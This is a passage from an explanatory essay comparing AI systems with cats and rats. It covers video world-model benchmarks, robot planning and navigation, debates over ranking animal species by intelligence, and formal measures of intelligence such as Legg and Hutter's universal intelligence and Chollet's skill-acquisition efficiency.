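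The researchers then repaired the clips so that the noise no longer revealed the answer. Their own world model dropped from 99.4% to 70.8%, and one version of V-JEPA 2 dropped from 87.3% to 69.4%. Like Clever Hans, the models could have been responding to a cue nobody had noticed. The new scores are still well above chance, so the models have learned something about how objects behave, though much less than the old scores suggested.

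A network may also contain information that isn't reflected in its surprise. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of several video models, including V-JEPA 2. The classifiers distinguished possible from impossible IntPhys 2 videos with roughly 55% to 68% accuracy, better than guessing but far below people.

### What models expect and what they see

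Older chatbots often reported what usually happens instead of what a video showed. In *From Priors to Perception*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-4o a video of a ball rolling past a row of dominoes without touching them. The dominoes stayed up, but GPT-4o described the usual collision. In another video, dominoes fell without being hit, and GPT-4o explained this with a transfer of energy that hadn't happened.

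Poor vision and ignorance of physics don't fully explain the failure. A smaller model that made the same kind of mistake could identify the gap between ball and dominoes when the researchers asked about a single frame. Extra training on physics questions made its false explanations more elaborate. Training on matched pairs of expected and unexpected events helped much more, raising the share of pairs in which it judged both videos correctly from 14% to 42%, compared with 31% for GPT-4o.

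Models also struggle with properties that nobody can see directly, such as how slippery a surface is. *PhysMind* (2026) reports results on pairs of scenes in which the objects start in the same positions but differ in a hidden property, so the scenes end differently. GPT-5.5 got both scenes right in about 22% of pairs, slightly less than random guessing would. Newer models may do better. A cat deals with this kind of problem when it tests a wobbly branch with one paw, but the scenes in IntPhys 2 don't require models to solve it.

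Villar-Corrales and colleagues also built a test that combines sight and sound. In its hardest part, a model watches cups move, with a particular sound for each movement. It then hears only a series of sounds and must work out where a ball hidden under one of the cups ended up. People were right 84% of the time, and no model did better than chance. The task resembles the invisible displacement test that most cats fail, but it also requires learning what each sound means.

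Gemini-4 Argon did better on an easier part, where sounds stand for steps on a grid and the order of the steps doesn't matter. It scored 61% without a hint and 76% when the instructions hinted that counting the sounds was enough, so some of its failures came from not spotting that method.

### A robot arm that plans

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-wrote, tested his method on real robots. The researchers gave a robot arm a photograph of the result they wanted. The system generated thousands of possible movements, predicted the embedding that would result from each, and chose the movement whose predicted embedding was closest to the photograph's. The arm made that movement, the camera took a new picture, and the system planned again.

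The researchers tested the system ten times on each task in each of two laboratories it had never seen. The arm moved a cup to the right place in 16 of 20 attempts and a box in 13. When it only had to grasp the object, it succeeded 13 times with the cup and 5 times with the box. Oddly, the longer task went better. The researchers also supplied photographs of its intermediate stages, which may have helped, and luck matters a lot in 20 attempts. Octo, a rival system that imitates recorded movements, moved the cup to the right place in only 3 of 20 attempts, so planning with a world model had a clear advantage.

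But the arm was slow and needed a lot of help. Each movement covered at most about 13 centimetres and took 16 seconds to plan, so a full sequence of 18 movements took nearly five minutes to plan. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked. They supplied the intermediate photographs because the system's predictions get worse the further ahead they go.

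### Homes, hillsides and roads

Indoor navigation is one of the things robots do best. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), who reviews his own dated predictions every year, calls the indoor navigation of Amazon's Astro robot and Matic's robot vacuum impressive, although neither can handle steps. This matters for comparing robots with rats, because the best evidence that rats understand the physical world comes from mazes, most of them flat. A robot that builds a map could plausibly match a rat on a flat floor.

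Robots that have to rely on a learned world model do much worse. Villar-Corrales and colleagues tested several systems in simulated houses that none had seen in training. The system using their own world model reached a goal about two seconds away in 92% of attempts, but reached a goal in another room, five to ten metres away, in only 1.7%. The best system overall, which had learned by trial and error in the simulator, reached the other room about a quarter of the time. Tolman's rats had explored their mazes beforehand, but these systems could not explore the houses first, so the fair comparison is with a rat's first few minutes in a strange building.

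Handling household objects is harder, but comparing robots with cats is least useful here because cats can't do the chores these robots are given. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence sent a wheeled robot with two arms into homes it had never seen, where it cleaned kitchens and bedrooms. The company said the robot still often made mistakes, both in choosing what to do and in moving. Later that year it trained a newer model on the robots' own attempts and on corrections from people, and reported that this roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks. With the newer model, the robots could make espresso and fold laundry.

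Brooks expects robot hands to remain far worse than human hands beyond 2036. He may be right, but cats don't have hands, so a robot can be very clumsy with buttons by human standards and still handle objects better than a cat does.

Cats move very well over difficult ground, and four-legged robots have become good at this too. *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes an hour-long hike in the Alps that a robot called ANYmal finished in the time recommended for people. The robot used its view of the ground ahead to place its feet, but relied on contact with the ground when snow or plants made that view misleading. Walking on a mountain path is still much easier than jumping onto a narrow fence. Brooks says that four-legged robots slip too often and can't open unfamiliar doors, and that videos of dancing humanoids show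 routines practised for one particular floor.

In his mid-2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks says that no laboratory has yet demonstrated a robot that can get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter. In his January scorecard, he excludes small four-legged robots because they are unsafe near children and can only scramble. That is reasonable if the aim is a useful household robot, but these robots are the relevant ones for the house-cat claim, because a cat is also a small four-legged animal that scrambles.

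Self-driving cars are LeCun's other example. Waymo runs taxis without drivers in several American cities, but people still help them. Remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and paid helpers close doors that passengers leave open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars sent so many requests for human confirmation at dark signals that the staff fell behind, and stationary cars blocked junctions. In May 2026, according to Brooks, Waymo stopped using motorways after safety incidents. LeCun is right that no car can yet drive everywhere without help, but cats and rats can't drive either, so this is little evidence about whether AI has reached their level.

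### The embodied Turing test and the robot dog

Alan Turing's test asks whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. *Catalyzing next-generation artificial intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023) proposed an equivalent for animals, the embodied Turing test. An artificial animal passes if it deals with its surroundings as skilfully as the living one. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump from tree to tree. LeCun is one of the paper's many co-authors.

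This is a much better way of stating the house-cat claim than "smarter than a cat", because it specifies the animal and the tasks. Each species has its own test, so a machine could pass the squirrel test and fail the beaver test without anyone having to decide which animal is more intelligent. The researchers also recommend using virtual animals, which avoids having to build a squirrel's muscles. But a designer still has to choose which of an animal's skills to include, and a machine built for only those skills might pass without having the flexibility that the test is supposed to measure.

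In 2018, Brooks predicted that no robot would seem "as intelligent, as attentive, and as faithful, as a dog" before 2048. He said such a robot was much harder to achieve than most people imagined and that "we are not at all there". He also predicted that no AI system would have an ongoing existence, with each day different from the last, at the level of a mouse before 2030. Both predictions were still open in his mid-2026 update.

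He is an unusually well-informed sceptic. A company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes, and he now runs another that makes warehouse robots, which gives him a commercial reason to criticise humanoid robots. But his prediction is difficult to test. It gives just the earliest possible date, so only early success could prove it wrong, and it depends on how a robot seems to people. People get attached to their robot vacuums, and an owner might well call a robot faithful long before an animal psychologist would call it as intelligent as a dog.

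### Blaming the body

A robot can fail because its gripper is clumsy, its cameras are poor or its computer is slow, so failure alone doesn't show a lack of intelligence.

Slowness is the clearest example. A glass that slides off a table one metre high hits the floor in

√(2 × 1 / 9.8) ≈ 0.45 seconds

while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to choose a single movement on one graphics card. More computing power would shorten that without teaching the system anything about glasses.

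Limited sensory input also explains some failures. In the tests by Villar-Corrales and colleagues, people could tell whether sound and picture matched in time about 95% of the time at 30 frames a second, but only 72% of the time at two frames a second. Some models received between 1.6 and five frames a second. Some also accepted only one audio channel, which makes it hard to locate a sound, and every model did badly at that task.

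Poor robot hands are a less convincing explanation for AI's failures at physical tasks. V-JEPA 2's robot training data came from people remotely controlling the same kind of arm the AI uses. If a person can do a job with a particular gripper, the gripper isn't what stops the AI from doing it. But the operators could see the room directly, so the camera could still be the problem.

Some failures also happen without a physical body. In the simulated houses, Villar-Corrales and colleagues replaced their world model's estimate of how close each candidate route would come to the goal with a perfect one. Success in reaching the nearer rooms rose from 1.7% to 46.5%. The simulated body was the same in both cases, so much of the problem lay in the model's estimates.

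The usual reply to the objection is that controlling a body is part of an animal's intelligence. Moravec called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", resting on much older knowledge of how to perceive and move. Brooks calls a machine situated if it responds to its surroundings, and embodied if it pushes on the world and senses the resulting forces on itself. A talking robot head can be situated without being embodied. He thinks current training methods ignore forces and inertia, and turn robots into "just apps with legs and arms".

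This reply is right about predicting forces, which is as much a part of *f* as predicting where a ball will roll, but it can't be right about everything a body does. A cat that breaks a leg becomes a worse climber without becoming less intelligent. Its intelligence shows in how quickly it finds another way onto the sofa. Martin Hebert, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a similar example in O'Brien's article. A person whose knee hurts in the morning walks a little differently without thinking about it, thanks to a general model of balance somewhere in the brain and nervous system. A robot test could lock one joint and time how long the robot takes to adapt, which would be a better measure of its intelligence than whether it can already climb the stairs.

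### Which of LeCun's statements hold up

GPT-6 Astra's score on IntPhys 2 is hard to reconcile with his 2026 remarks that language models are helpless in the physical world and useless on video, especially as V-JEPA 2 scores close to chance. Physical Intelligence also built its household robots' software on a model that had already learned from images and text, so this technology is useful in robots.

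LeCun's complaint that almost no AI agents can predict the outcomes of their actions is also too broad. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how GPT-6 Astra played unfamiliar games whose goals it had to discover. It worked out the rules of each game, wrote them down in its own shorthand and used them to plan. On 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the typical person. The rules it worked out are a world model in LeCun's sense, although the games are abstract and turn-based.

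His statements about robots are stronger. He is right that no machine can do everything a house cat does and that there are no general-purpose domestic robots, although millions of homes have robots that clean floors. The claim that no robot understands the physical world nearly as well as a rat is plausible for climbing, squeezing through clutter and coping with things that move or give way. It is doubtful for finding the way across a flat floor. Nobody has tested the claim directly, but someone could do so by putting a small legged robot and a rat, one at a time, into the same cluttered and unfamiliar room, with something worth finding on a high shelf.

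## Whether animal species can be ranked on one ladder

A contest like that would show which of the two did better in that room. It wouldn't place the winner above or below a cat, because that requires a ranking of animals, and biologists have argued for more than fifty years about whether one exists.

### The branching tree

The best-known attack on the ladder dates from 1969, when William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell asked why comparative psychology, the study of how minds differ between species, had no theory. They complained that psychologists would test a fish, a rat, a cat and a monkey and treat the results as a history of intelligence. But all four are alive today, on separate branches of the evolutionary tree. Cats did not descend from rats, nor humans from cats. The last common ancestor of rats, cats and humans was a small mammal that lived alongside the dinosaurs, and all three lineages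 have been evolving since. *It's just evolution* (Brodbeck and Brodbeck, 2015) lists the 1969 paper with several later ones that object to comparing species merely for the sake of comparing them.

The lineages didn't split in the order the ladder suggests. The lineage that led to cats split off before rodents and primates diverged, so humans are more closely related to rats than to cats.

People who call one animal "higher" than another may have any of three orders in mind. The first is descent, in which ancestors come before their descendants. One living species is almost never the ancestor of another, though the African wildcat and the house cat come close to this relationship. The second is first appearance, in which older kinds of animal come before newer ones. Treating newer as higher gives absurd results. Birds would rank above mammals because they appeared later, and house cats would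 rank above humans because people domesticated the cat about 10,000 years ago, when *Homo sapiens* was already some 300,000 years old.

Darwin's tree doesn't rule out ranking species by ability. *Before Linnaeus and Darwin* describes the tree as having no fixed apex and no predetermined direction. That is right about descent, but the species at the tips of the tree can still be ranked by weight or by speed, as a cheetah is faster than a tortoise. Whether they can also be ranked by intelligence depends on whether intelligence is enough like weight, a single quantity that each species has more or less of.

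### Great apes and other primates

The case for ranking species on one ladder is strongest among primates. Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, collected decades of experiments on nine kinds of problem, such as sliding food off a bent wire, pulling the right one of several crossed strings and picking the odd one out. In one experiment, seven chimpanzees and 16 macaques tried 40 bent wires, and the chimpanzees did better on every type. Each procedure produced a ranking of the genera (groups of closely related species) tested. The 30 rankings covered 24 genera in total, but most compared only a handful.

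The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which a genus could be good at problems in general, or especially good at one kind. They found no genus that was especially good at one kind, but genera differed in overall performance, and great apes did significantly better than the other groups.

Two of the ranking rules probably exaggerate how far apart the genera are. If genus A did significantly better than genus C, and B came in between without differing significantly from either, the researchers usually ranked them A, B, C instead of declaring ties. They also left out procedures in which no genus did better than another. Neither rule explains why great apes kept coming first. Even so, Deaner and his colleagues call the idea of ranking animals on a one-dimensional scale "flawed". Their narrower claim is that some primates have one or more abilities that help with many kinds of problem.

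Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, reached a similar result without testing any animals. They searched more than 4,000 articles, published over 75 years, for reports of primates inventing a new solution, learning from one another, using tools or extracting hidden food. They added an existing collection of reports of deception, and corrected all five counts for how much each species had been studied. To avoid counting the same event twice, they removed most cases that fitted two categories, such as a newly invented use of a tool.

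Across 62 species, all five measures went together, with correlations averaging about 0.6. The researchers summarised them by principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sum of the measures that captures as much of the variation between species as possible. That single component accounted for 65% of the variation. Roughly the same figure follows from the correlations alone. If five measures all correlate with one another at *r*, the first component's share is

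share = (1 + 4*r*) / 5

which is 68% when *r* is 0.6. When *r* is zero the share is still 20%, so a component that "explains" a fifth of the variation in five measures explains nothing.

On this general score, where zero is the average for the species studied, apes averaged 1.55, Old World monkeys −0.02, New World monkeys −0.26, and prosimians (lemurs and their relatives) −0.48. Only the gap between apes and the rest was statistically significant. High scores had also evolved at least four times, in great apes, macaques, baboons and capuchins. Capuchins are New World monkeys, which are more distantly related to humans than Old World monkeys are, yet they score higher than many Old World monkeys. Even among primates, then, ranking species by ability does not rank them by how closely they are related to humans.

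Counts of reports are biased because researchers look for tool use in animals already famous for it, and correcting for the number of articles can't fully remove that bias. According to *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds, non-human primates*, three genera (chimpanzees and bonobos, orangutans, and capuchins) accounted for 96% of the tool use in an earlier count by Reader and Laland. But Reader and colleagues found that their general score rose with brain volume and with performance in laboratory learning tests, which reporting bias alone probably can't explain.

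### Large brains and crowded ones

In 2007 Deaner and other colleagues asked which of eight measures of brain size best predicted the overall ability that his group had found in primates. Grand Valley State University's *Bigger Is Smarter!* reports that the size of the whole brain and the size of its outer layer, the neocortex, were both good predictors, but the measures that corrected for body size were not.

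This surprised the researchers, because almost everyone had been making the correction. Large bodies come with large brains, and body size alone accounts for more than 90% of the differences in brain size among primates, according to *Whatever you want*. Biologists had assumed that most of this extra tissue just runs the extra body, and that intelligence depends on whatever is left over. The usual measure is the encephalization quotient, or EQ. In the psychologist Harry Jerison's version, with both masses in grams,

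EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3))

An animal with an encephalization quotient (EQ) of 1 has the brain size expected of a mammal with its body size. Humans score highest, at about 7, which may be part of the measure's appeal. But *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* notes that EQ fails to predict how capuchins and gorillas compare on cognitive tests. Gorillas do better, although capuchins have the higher EQ.

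Absolute brain size has the opposite problem, since elephants and whales have bigger brains than people. Deaner accepts that some correction for body size is probably needed, partly because men have larger brains than women on average but there is no consistent difference in IQ. He objects only to correcting for body size completely.

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has proposed counting neurons instead, because two brains of the same weight can contain very different numbers of them. In her method, researchers dissolve brain tissue in detergent until only the cell nuclei remain, shake the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly, and count those in a few small samples under a microscope. An antibody marks the nuclei that belong to neurons. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* (Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues, 2017), which Herculano-Houzel co-wrote, reports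 the results of using this method on eight species of Carnivora, the order of mammals that includes cats, dogs and bears. The table gives the paper's figures for five of those species, with EQs calculated from the recorded brain and body masses.

| Animal | Brain mass | EQ | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown bear | 315 g | 0.53 | 251 million |
| Lion | 199 g | 0.52 | 545 million |
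| Dog | 86 g | 0.99 | 528 million |
| Cat | 35 g | 1.07 | 250 million |
| Raccoon | 34 g | 0.84 | 438 million |

The cat comes first by EQ, fourth by brain mass and last by cortical neurons. It has nearly as many cortical neurons as the brown bear, although the bear's cortex is nine times as heavy. Cats rank above dogs by EQ but below them by cortical neurons.

The neuron counts also come from very few animals: one cat, one lion, one bear, two dogs and two raccoons. The researchers counted the neurons in half of each brain and doubled the result. The golden retriever had about 625 million cortical neurons and the smaller, mixed-breed dog had 429 million. One of the raccoons had 512 million, more than the smaller dog. The error in each count is under 10%, so the twofold gap between the cat and the dogs' average is too big to be a counting mistake, but nobody can tell from one cat how much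 cats vary.

More seriously, none of these animals took an intelligence test. Neuron counts might predict ability across carnivorans, as brain size does across primates, but that still has to be shown. EQ can also mislead in this group. *Why big brains?* cites evidence that carnivorans' brain size has lagged behind their body size in evolution, so a lineage that grew quickly may have a low EQ without having lost any ability. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* points out that virtually all research on why some brains became large relies on correlations.

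### Self-control in 36 species

In 2014 Evan MacLean and many colleagues published a direct comparison of 567 animals from 36 species, mostly primates. *The comparative science of "self-control"* describes the two tasks they used. In the cylinder task, an animal learns to take food from an opaque tube by reaching in at one end. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube. The animal passes if it still goes to the end, and fails if it reaches straight for the food and bumps into the wall. In the A-not-B task, the experimenter repeatedly puts food in the same cup, then moves it to a different cup in full view of the animal. In *Brain size matters when it comes to animal self-control* (2014), one of the researchers says squirrels and gerbils tended to go back to the old cup.

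Absolute brain size was the best predictor of how well a species did, but this result depends heavily on the primates, which weakens the case for extending Deaner's finding to a much wider range of animals. Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, point to separate analyses by MacLean's group. The link between brain size and self-control was significant among monkeys and apes (*p* < 0.01). Among the other mammals *p* was 0.71, meaning that if brain size made no difference, about 71% of such studies would still find a link at least as strong as the one observed.

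Both analyses took account of the evolutionary tree, and Hodos and Campbell would have recognised why this is needed. All the great apes have large brains and do well on the cylinder task, but they inherited much of this from the same ancestors, so the species are not independent pieces of evidence.

*Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation* (2018) reported that house cats do about as well as chimpanzees on the cylinder task, and its subtitle adds that the size of the apparatus matters rather than the size of the brain. Two years earlier, *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* had reported the same for three members of the crow family, whose brains are far smaller than a cat's. Another study found a *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* (a perching bird). Parrots, like great apes, will wait a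 long time for a better reward, but their results on the cylinder task led another team to ask, in *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation*, whether the fault lay with the birds or the test.

Dunbar and Shultz think the two tasks measure different things. On A-not-B, only monkeys and apes did better than chance. On the cylinder task, the major groups didn't differ significantly, and if anything the carnivores did slightly better than the monkeys and apes, with the rodents close behind. So rodents look far below monkeys on one test of "self-control" and about level with them on the other. Dunbar and Shultz also examined five tasks, all supposedly tests of inhibition, that earlier researchers had given to the same seven primate species. Scores fell into two groups. One of the tasks requires the animal to choose between two swing doors, one of which will knock the food off a shelf, and this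 choice seems to have more to do with understanding doors than with holding back.

The reanalysis itself rests on little data, though. The cylinder comparison includes two species of rodent and two of carnivore, and some of the correlations between tasks rest on four species, so a real relationship could easily go undetected. The reanalysis gives good reason to distrust the single ranking from 2014, but it's too weak to establish a different one.

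### Good at one thing, good at another?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. This is one of the most reliable findings in psychology, and it lets researchers extract a general factor, known as *g*, that typically accounts for about 40% of the variation in people's scores. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviewed the evidence for a similar factor within other species and concluded that it probably exists in rodents and primates.

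Animal behaviour that looks intelligent can be a fixed routine. A digging wasp measures its hole before it puts a larva and some prey inside, but if it is interrupted at any stage, it has to begin the whole sequence again. Burkart and colleagues treat a mind made only of such specialised routines as the null hypothesis, to be rejected if individuals that are good at one task are also good at unrelated ones. They argue that humans and other vertebrates have both inherited specialisations and skills built up through a general learning ability. They also say that a common factor in test scores counts as intelligence only if other evidence links it to reasoning and flexibility. Researchers had begun to look for such links in rodents but had hardly tried in primates.

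The article drew 28 published commentaries, including a request for evidence and a call to move beyond the great chain of being, the old name for the ladder. Flaim and Blaisdell have since extended this research to pigeons in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (2024).

The best summary of the numbers, *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues, 2020), found only weak correlations between animals' performances on different tests. The average of 555 correlations was 0.185, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. That is reliably above zero, but squaring it shows that performance on one test accounts for about 3% of the variation in another, so knowing that a mouse is quick at mazes would barely help predict how it will do with a puzzle box.

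A correlation this weak can still produce what looks like a strong general factor. For five measures with an average correlation of 0.185, the formula gives a first component that explains 35% of the variance, not far below the usual figure for people. But 20 of those percentage points would be there even if the measures were uncorrelated. This is part of why Poirier and colleagues warn against relying on such components and recommend analysing the traits themselves.

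Poirier's result is compatible with Reader's, because Poirier's correlations describe individuals and Reader's general factor describes differences between species. Traits can be correlated across species without being correlated among the members of one species. Mammal species with longer legs tend to have longer pregnancies, because both go with being large, but an individual elephant's leg length probably does very little to predict the length of her pregnancy. Similarly, chimpanzees could outdo lemurs at nearly everything even if a chimpanzee that was good with tools was no better than average at remembering where food was. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* argues that *g* is a feature of a population, not a measure of how general any one individual's abilities are. A general factor found among mice therefore can't show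 whether a mouse ranks above or below a cat.

### Macphail's challenge

In the 1980s the psychologist Euan Macphail took the most radical position in this debate, proposing that vertebrates other than humans don't differ in intelligence, either in kind or in degree. On his view, a goldfish fails where a monkey succeeds because the experimenter has chosen lights the fish can't see well, a lever it can't work or a reward it doesn't much want. He argued that the differences in intelligence would disappear if experiments allowed for what animals can perceive, how they move and what they care about.

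Macphail's hypothesis is partly a provocation. Zentall (2021), in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, treats it as a challenge to find conditions in which an animal can show what it can do. He reviews tests on pigeons and finds that the birds either have the ability in question or make the same kinds of mistakes as people.

Animal research gives Macphail's hypothesis a good deal of support. Mice learned a labyrinth about a thousand times faster than they learn standard laboratory tasks, and cats that failed to choose the right string may not have cared which one they pulled. But the hypothesis is very hard to refute, because someone can always suggest another reason why a test was unfair.

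Deaner and colleagues address the risk of unfair tests by comparing animals on nine unrelated kinds of problem. A single failure might come from poor eyesight or boredom, but if the same animals do worse on all nine, it is less likely that each test happened to be unfair to them. They chose primates because most rely on vision and have fairly good hands, so the same apparatus suits most of them. The argument works well for primates but weakens as the animals become less alike, because an animal that can't see the apparatus properly or grip it would score worse on all nine.

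*Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* cites a critic's more basic objection that nobody can say whether species differ in how much intelligence they have, because no agreed definition gives it a scale. The review accepts this and recommends comparing specific abilities that researchers can define and measure. That seems sensible, and it means there is no basis for either Macphail's claim that species don't differ in intelligence or a ranking of them on one ladder.

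### Crows, cuttlefish and nutcrackers

The old ladder ran from fish through reptiles and birds to mammals, with primates near the top. Crows don't fit this order. Their ancestors and ours separated more than 300 million years ago, and a crow's brain has no layered neocortex like a mammal's. Yet *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) reports that ravens, which belong to the crow family, performed about as well as great apes on tests of these skills.

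The last common ancestor of cephalopods and vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago and was probably something like a worm. An octopus has around 500 million neurons, about as many as a dog has in its cortex, but most of them are in its arms. Octopuses learn to open jars. Dunbar and Shultz cite work in which cuttlefish, which are also cephalopods, do well at waiting for a better reward and at a task in which an animal gets the larger reward only by choosing the smaller one.

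These animals show that sophisticated behaviour doesn't arrive in a fixed sequence of stages, and that we can't infer an animal's ability from its position on the evolutionary tree. They don't by themselves rule out ranking species by ability, because ravens and chimpanzees might share a rung. But *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, from 2025, questions the common assumption that distantly related species have evolved more or less the same general intelligence, much as birds and bats both evolved wings. Two animals with matching scores on a test can solve the same problem, but they may solve it in different ways and might then differ sharply on the next one.

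Specialists are a bigger problem for the ladder. Clark's nutcracker, a relative of the crows from the mountains of western North America, buries tens of thousands of pine seeds in autumn and digs up many of them months later, sometimes through snow. Its brain weighs a few grams and a gorilla's weighs around 500, but there's no sign that a gorilla could remember nearly as many hiding places. Burkart and colleagues use food-storing as their example of how natural selection can give a species an excellent memory for one purpose without making it better at other things. A supporter of a general ranking can reply that one special talent doesn't matter if an animal is ordinary at everything else, but someone then has to decide which talents count as special and which as general.

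That decision tends to favour humans and the animals most like us. Currie, Jelbert and colleagues think a central problem in research on brain size is the habit of using humans and other great apes as the benchmark. Even when humans are compared with their closest relatives, the result depends on what the test covers. In an earlier study that the raven researchers describe, children aged two and a half scored about the same as chimpanzees on problems about the physical world, but did much better than chimpanzees or orangutans on social ones.

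### How far a ranking goes

There is good evidence that great apes have more general problem-solving ability than other primates. It comes from both laboratory tests and reports of behaviour elsewhere, which have different weaknesses. Greater ability is also associated with larger brains. The order below the apes is less clear. Reader and colleagues found no significant difference in average ability between Old World monkeys, New World monkeys and prosimians. Dunbar and Shultz found that prosimians scored below monkeys and apes on most tasks, but that marmosets and tamarins, which are monkeys, scored like prosimians.

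Nobody has established whether rats or cats are more intelligent. Neuron counts favour the cat, with 250 million in the cortex against roughly 30 million for a rat. Experiments have revealed more about what rats can do, but that is because rats have been studied more. The methods that worked for primates would be hard to apply to rats and cats, because a rat explores with its nose and whiskers, while a cat hunts largely by sight and hearing and may refuse to take part. A fair comparison would need many unrelated problems that both animals could perceive, were physically able to solve and wanted to solve. Even then, the rat might do better on some and the cat on others.

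## Measures meant to cover animals and machines alike

Food puzzles might rank a rat and a cat, which both have legs, eyes and an appetite. A language model has none of these, so ranking all three would take a more abstract measure, and it isn't obvious that there is one. In Axios' *AI's flawed human yardstick* (2024), Blake Richards, who works on computer science and neuroscience at McGill University, says that researchers have no widely accepted definition of intelligence and therefore no general test for it.

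Some researchers have proposed measures of intelligence for both animals and machines, based on success across all possible environments or on speed of learning. LeCun has also compared the size of language models with that of a cat's brain, which suggests a cruder measure, computing power.

### Success in every possible environment

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed the most ambitious of these measures, intended to work for people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. They collected dozens of definitions of intelligence and summarized them as an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

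To turn this into mathematics, they assumed very little about the agent. It receives observations and chooses actions. After each action, the environment returns a new observation and a reward, which is just a number. Animal researchers work in a similar way, because they can't explain a task to a rat and have to guide it with food. The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's intelligence. The Σ adds up the results for every environment a computer could simulate, from a coin-guessing game to chess. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and the total reward in any environment is at most 1.

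*K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The term 2^(−*K*(μ)) is a weight that halves with every extra bit. If the shortest program is 10 bits long, the weight is 1/1,024, and if it is 20 bits long, the weight is about one in a million.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simple ones more weight because they think an intelligent agent should follow Occam's razor and prefer the simplest explanation that fits what it has seen. IQ tests are based on the same principle. The expected answer after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to giving simple environments more weight, but supports judging intelligence by decisions in many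 environments.

The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random comes near the bottom. One that keeps a table of which actions have worked does better, and one that also looks two steps ahead does better still. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, ranks below the agent with the table, because chess is one complicated environment and Deep Blue is useless in all the others. Legg and Hutter don't know where a person would rank. They suggest people might not do much better than some learning programs, because so much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses, a doubt that also applies to cats.

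Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because that requires knowing the shortest program for each environment. To confirm that a program is the shortest, one would have to rule out every shorter one. Some of those run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will stop.

The measure can be approximated, though. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) generated random programs in a tiny programming language with eight symbols and used each as an environment. They discarded any program that ran too long and averaged an agent's rewards over the rest. They also ran each program a second time with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero. The test worked for comparing simple learning programs. A language model could probably take it too, but a cat couldn't, because the test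 consists entirely of numbers.

### Choosing the reference machine

Even a perfect calculation would leave a more serious problem, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in or, in Legg and Hutter's terms, on the reference machine that runs it. For example, a program that simulates a falling cup is much shorter in a language with a built-in command for gravity.

Switching machines changes *K* by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. That difference hardly matters for many purposes, but *K* is an exponent in the formula, so a difference of 10 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about 1,000.

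Suppose there were only two environments, a number puzzle and a simulated kitchen. A language model earns 0.9 in the puzzle and 0.1 in the kitchen, and a cat does the reverse. If the puzzle takes 20 bits to describe and the kitchen takes 30, the model's overall score is about nine times the cat's. On a machine with physics built in, the kitchen might take 20 bits and the puzzle 30, and the cat's score would then be about nine times the model's, even though both perform exactly as before.

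Legg and Veness wrote that a simple reference machine emphasises small mathematical and logical problems, much like those in IQ tests, and that a richer one might include three-dimensional space and elementary physics. They used a simple one because it was easier to build. The choice of machine therefore determines how much a cat's abilities count, which is what people dispute when they argue over the house-cat claim.

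Legg and Hutter hoped that the choice between simple reference machines would make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any behaviour a computer could carry out, including doing nothing, some reference machine gives that behaviour a score as close to the maximum as one likes. Such a machine gives almost all the weight to an environment where any agent that departs from the chosen behaviour never gets a reward again. The theoretical agent that gets the top score on one machine can get nearly the lowest on another.

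Leike and Hutter consider such machines unnatural, and nobody would choose one in practice. But they report that no one has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. They also prove that if one agent does better than another in some environment, it does worse in a different one, because there is always an environment that rewards exactly what the second agent would do. So a cat and a language model can't be ranked across all possible environments unless someone chooses how to weight those environments.

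### Speed of learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist François Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. His definition takes into account what the system knew at the start, how much experience it gets and how far the new tasks differ from what it has met before. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill, the one that needed less practice counts as more intelligent.

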